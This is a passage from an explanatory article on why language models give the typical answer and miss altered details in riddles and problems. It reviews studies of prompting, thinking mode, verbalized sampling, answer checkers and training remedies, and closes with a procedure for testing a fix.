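Only DeepSeek R1's gain of 0.041 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making 12 comparisons. Without a correction, 12 independent tests of useless prompts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. The researchers used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on. DeepSeek's p-value rose from 0.0032 to 0.038, just below the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for GPT-5.4's loss of 0.044 rose from 0.018 to 0.18, so the safer conclusion is that listing conditions didn't help GPT-5.4, not that it did harm.

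GPT-5.4 missed about half of the questions in which an object had to be present, so it had room to improve, but listing conditions raised its accuracy on the original questions by only 0.4 percentage points.

The same prompt had appeared to work on HOB, the researchers' larger set of 500 questions, which doesn't use minimal pairs. The share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right all ten times rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. The gain appeared both when the hidden requirement applied (from 71.8% to 82.4%) and when it didn't (from 58.9% to 70.9%), so it wasn't just a shift toward caution. The two tests differ in wording, format and marking, and the researchers can't say which difference explains the conflicting results.

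The format seems a good candidate explanation. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply, so a model that does no hidden reasoning has to choose before it lists any conditions. Jo describes the same ordering problem. The 12 results are therefore good evidence against relying on such a prompt where the answer must come first, but weaker evidence against structured reasoning in general.

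Paired scoring also revealed flaws in two prompts that would have passed an ordinary test. On HOB, prompting Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised its overall score from 51.2% to 57.8%. But its score on questions with a hidden requirement, which the prompt was meant to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%, so the whole gain came from questions without one. The other prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was missing. DeepSeek R1 still did well when the requirement applied, but it took unneeded precautions 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

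Telling a model to check its answer can have side effects too. *AfriSyCo* (2026) examines how assertive wording affects models' answers to questions involving African-language content. An instruction to verify independently made models choose the suggested answer less often on average, but it nearly doubled the extra effect of assertive wording, from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points. A developer who tested the instruction only with tentatively worded suggestions would have overestimated its benefit.

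### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

Thinking mode fixed the car wash question for most of the GPT models that chorrocks tried. But *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that it can also make typicality errors more common.

One of their puzzles alters the famous problem about a pair of breeding rabbits, whose numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model considered that reading but dismissed it as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and solved the usual problem. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a game of moving discs between pegs, and the model treated this as a typo.

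The researchers altered 34 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and wrote 80 altered puzzles. Four of their comparisons used the same model with thinking mode off and on:

| Model | Altered puzzles, off | Altered puzzles, on | Altered AIME, off | Altered AIME, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 42.7% | 20.8% |
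| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 50.7% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 52.2% | 46.1% |

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to reinterpret an odd condition. To track this, the researchers compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on. Accuracy held up until that share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply.

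The 80 puzzles came from only ten basic ideas, so they are less varied than 80 independent puzzles would be. The models were also told to reason step by step even with thinking mode off, so the table compares longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, not with no reasoning. Other comparisons may have the same flaw, since *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models keep reasoning when told not to. Its strictest control begins the reply with an unfinished answer for the model to complete.

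Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's thinking short after a set number of tokens:

| Limit on thinking | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| No early cut-off | 29.6% | 72.8% |

The shortest limit raised the score on altered problems by about 22 points and lowered it on the originals by 44. It would improve the overall score only if altered problems made up more than two-thirds of the work. Telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the conditions as written gave a better trade-off. Three versions of this hint raised the score on altered problems to between 36.0% and 42.6%, while the score on the originals stayed between 69.9% and 75.7%. With only 34 problems, the smaller of these gains could be due to chance.

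Those models date from early 2025 or before, and thinking isn't always harmful on altered problems. Malek and colleagues found that o3 did slightly better on simplified puzzles than on the originals. Comparisons from 2026 are mixed, though they cover other kinds of task. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the individual characters of a text, Qwen3.6-27B sometimes did better without thinking, and Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way on four tasks it had nearly mastered. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that switching thinking on in Qwen3 models fixed some failures to follow instructions and caused others.

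Average accuracy can hide such changes. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) therefore compares the two modes question by question. If $r_{01}$ is the share of questions that thinking corrects and $r_{10}$ the share that it spoils, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = r_{01} - r_{10}$$

Suppose thinking corrects 12% of the answers and makes another 9% wrong. Accuracy rises by only 3 points, although 21% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. If the answers it made wrong are the ones with unusual details, thinking has made the typicality errors worse even though average accuracy rose.

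### Asking for several answers at once

For requests with many good answers, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which needs no extra training:

1. Ask for several answers with probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and the probability of each.
2. The model writes a list with a number beside each joke.
3. Draw one joke at random in proportion to those numbers, a step that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) spells out.
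4. To get more jokes, repeat the request, because quality drops when a single list gets too long.

In one of their examples, the five jokes have probabilities of 0.18, 0.12, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. These add up to 0.62, so the first joke has a 29% chance of being selected (0.18/0.62) and the last has an 11% chance. The model writes the five probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would actually give each joke.

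The idea is that a model asked for a distribution of jokes will most likely reply with a varied list, instead of the single most typical joke it would probably give if asked for one. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. Users can also get more unusual answers by asking for ones with probabilities below some limit.

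The probabilities may not be necessary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared a request for all possible answers with the same request plus probabilities. They scored each set of 50 answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones and dividing by the best possible total:

| Model | Type of question | All answers | All answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
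| Llama 8B | Fixed list of answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | Fixed list of answers | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Llama 8B | Open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | Open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% |

Both prompts asked for every possible answer instead of a handful, so this isn't an exact repeat of the original method. But it suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking for a list, which lets the model avoid repeating what it has already written. Someone who only wants ideas can leave the probabilities out.

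Asking for a list can, however, lower the quality of the answers. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each question and asked for one answer at a time, 50 answers contained 13.7 distinct ones on average, with a mean quality of 4.9 out of 10. Asking for all the answers at once gave 27.8 distinct ones, but the mean quality fell to 3.7, and answers further down the list were worse.

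### Variety needs a way to choose

More variety helps with a question that has one right answer only if something can pick that answer out. Suppose that a more varied prompt makes the calendar answer to the cowboy riddle appear 30% of the time and the horse answer 70%. The user collects five independent replies. At least one is right with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, but the final result depends on how the user chooses:

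| How the user chooses | Chance of ending with the right answer |
|---|---|
| One reply at random | 30% |
| The majority of the five | 16% |
| A test that always recognises the right answer | 83% |

Majority voting makes the error worse here because the wrong answer is more common. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws a similar distinction for factual questions, predicting that varied replies make the right answer more likely to appear at least once but can't make the model consistently right.

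Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and that the user keeps sampling until it accepts one. The accepted answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.10} \approx 0.80$$

If the checker is another model with the same bias, it might accept 90% of the horse answers. Replacing 0.10 with 0.90 gives 0.31, hardly better than picking a reply at random, so the checker's independence matters as much as its general accuracy.

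*Lost in the Request* (2026) shows how to combine variety with checking. The researchers needed requests to email assistants rewritten in several styles, but when they asked for one rewrite at a time, they kept getting the same opening. They instead asked for six versions at once, each with a different framing. They used fixed rules to remove unsuitable versions, then favoured those whose openings had been used least so far. Judges had to approve the selected version. If none passed, the researchers asked again.

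For code, a tester can use tests to choose among a model's programs, provided the tests come from the specification and not from the program. The tester works out the expected results by hand before looking at the code, then deliberately writes the familiar wrong program and checks that the tests reject it. If the request is to square the sum of two numbers, the familiar wrong program adds their squares. Both programs give the same result when either number is zero, which is true of 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits from 0 to 9. One test with a random pair therefore misses the error 19% of the time, and two such tests both miss it about 4% of the time.

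If a model also has to write the tests, giving it only the specification in a fresh conversation prevents the faulty code from influencing them. The model's prior remains, so a person should still work out the expected result for each unusual detail.

### Changing the model through training

Variety can lead to better answers during reinforcement learning, because training rewards the right answers among the varied ones. If more variety raised the chance of a right answer from 1% to 5%, the share of eight-reply groups with no right answer to reinforce would fall from 92% to 66%. *PRISM* applies this reasoning to mathematics and code by training models to produce varied solutions on demand, and reports that the models kept their variety during later reinforcement learning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a related method that assigns special tokens to different ways of answering, on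 the grounds that repeated samples are useful only if they follow different lines of reasoning.

Springer and colleagues tackle the loss of variety earlier, starting in pretraining. They put short labels for topic, place, people and so on before each passage of text, so the models learn to write these labels and later write them before each answer.

In models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, the method closed about 73%, 56% and 85%, respectively, of the gap in story variety between the base model and an ordinary fine-tuned one. The method has to start in pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model with labels, they closed only about 23% of the gap.

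Accuracy hardly changed. The largest model averaged 62.3% on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is reassuring for anyone who wants more varied stories, but it gives no reason to expect fewer wrong answers to altered riddles.

Developers who already have a finished model can try a change that takes less compute. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes putting some of the base model's layers back into the post-trained model. On open-ended questions, this increased the variety of correct answers while keeping wrong ones rare, and verbalized sampling still worked when combined with this change.

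Training on altered problems is the most direct remedy for typicality errors, but it could easily teach a new default. A model that sees only altered riddles may learn that riddles never contain tricks, just as a model that has seen the car wash question too often may learn always to drive. Training on both members of each minimal pair would make this less likely, because a model that always gives the same answer is rewarded on at most one of them. The test should then use kinds of alteration that the training left out. A model trained on riddles with changed numbers should also face riddles with a removed condition and pictures with an extra leg. If it improves only on changed numbers, it has learned that pattern rather than to read the details.

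### A procedure for checking a fix

The first step is to write new minimal pairs and set them aside before adjusting the prompt or the model. The questions that revealed the problem can't be used to show that the fix worked, because whoever designed it had them in mind. The rules for CORE-100 are a good guide for the edits, and the order of the options should also vary between questions. People should answer both versions of each question before any model does.

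The next step is to run the old and new set-ups on both the original and the altered request in every pair, with the same settings, and count how many answers each change corrects and how many it spoils. Including the originals shows whether a change overcorrects. Suppose a fix raises accuracy on altered requests from 50% to 80% but lowers it on ordinary ones from 96% to 80%. If one request in 20 is altered, overall accuracy falls from about 94% to 80%. The fix might still be worth having if mistakes on altered requests are the dangerous ones, as in medicine, but the decision should take into account accuracy on both kinds of request.

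It helps to repeat each question several times. If a model's success rate on one question seems to rise from 60% to 70%, with 20 replies before the fix and 20 after, the margin of error on the change is about 29 points either way, so the gain could easily be luck. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 170 replies both before and after, so after the first few replies it is usually better to add new pairs.

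The last step is to test the fix inside the full prompt that the deployed system will use, with the same answer format and thinking settings, and to test it again whenever any of these changes. InterviewMate's prompt grew over several months through additions that each seemed reasonable. Jo noticed inconsistent replies during routine testing, and only then found that the system was giving the wrong answer.
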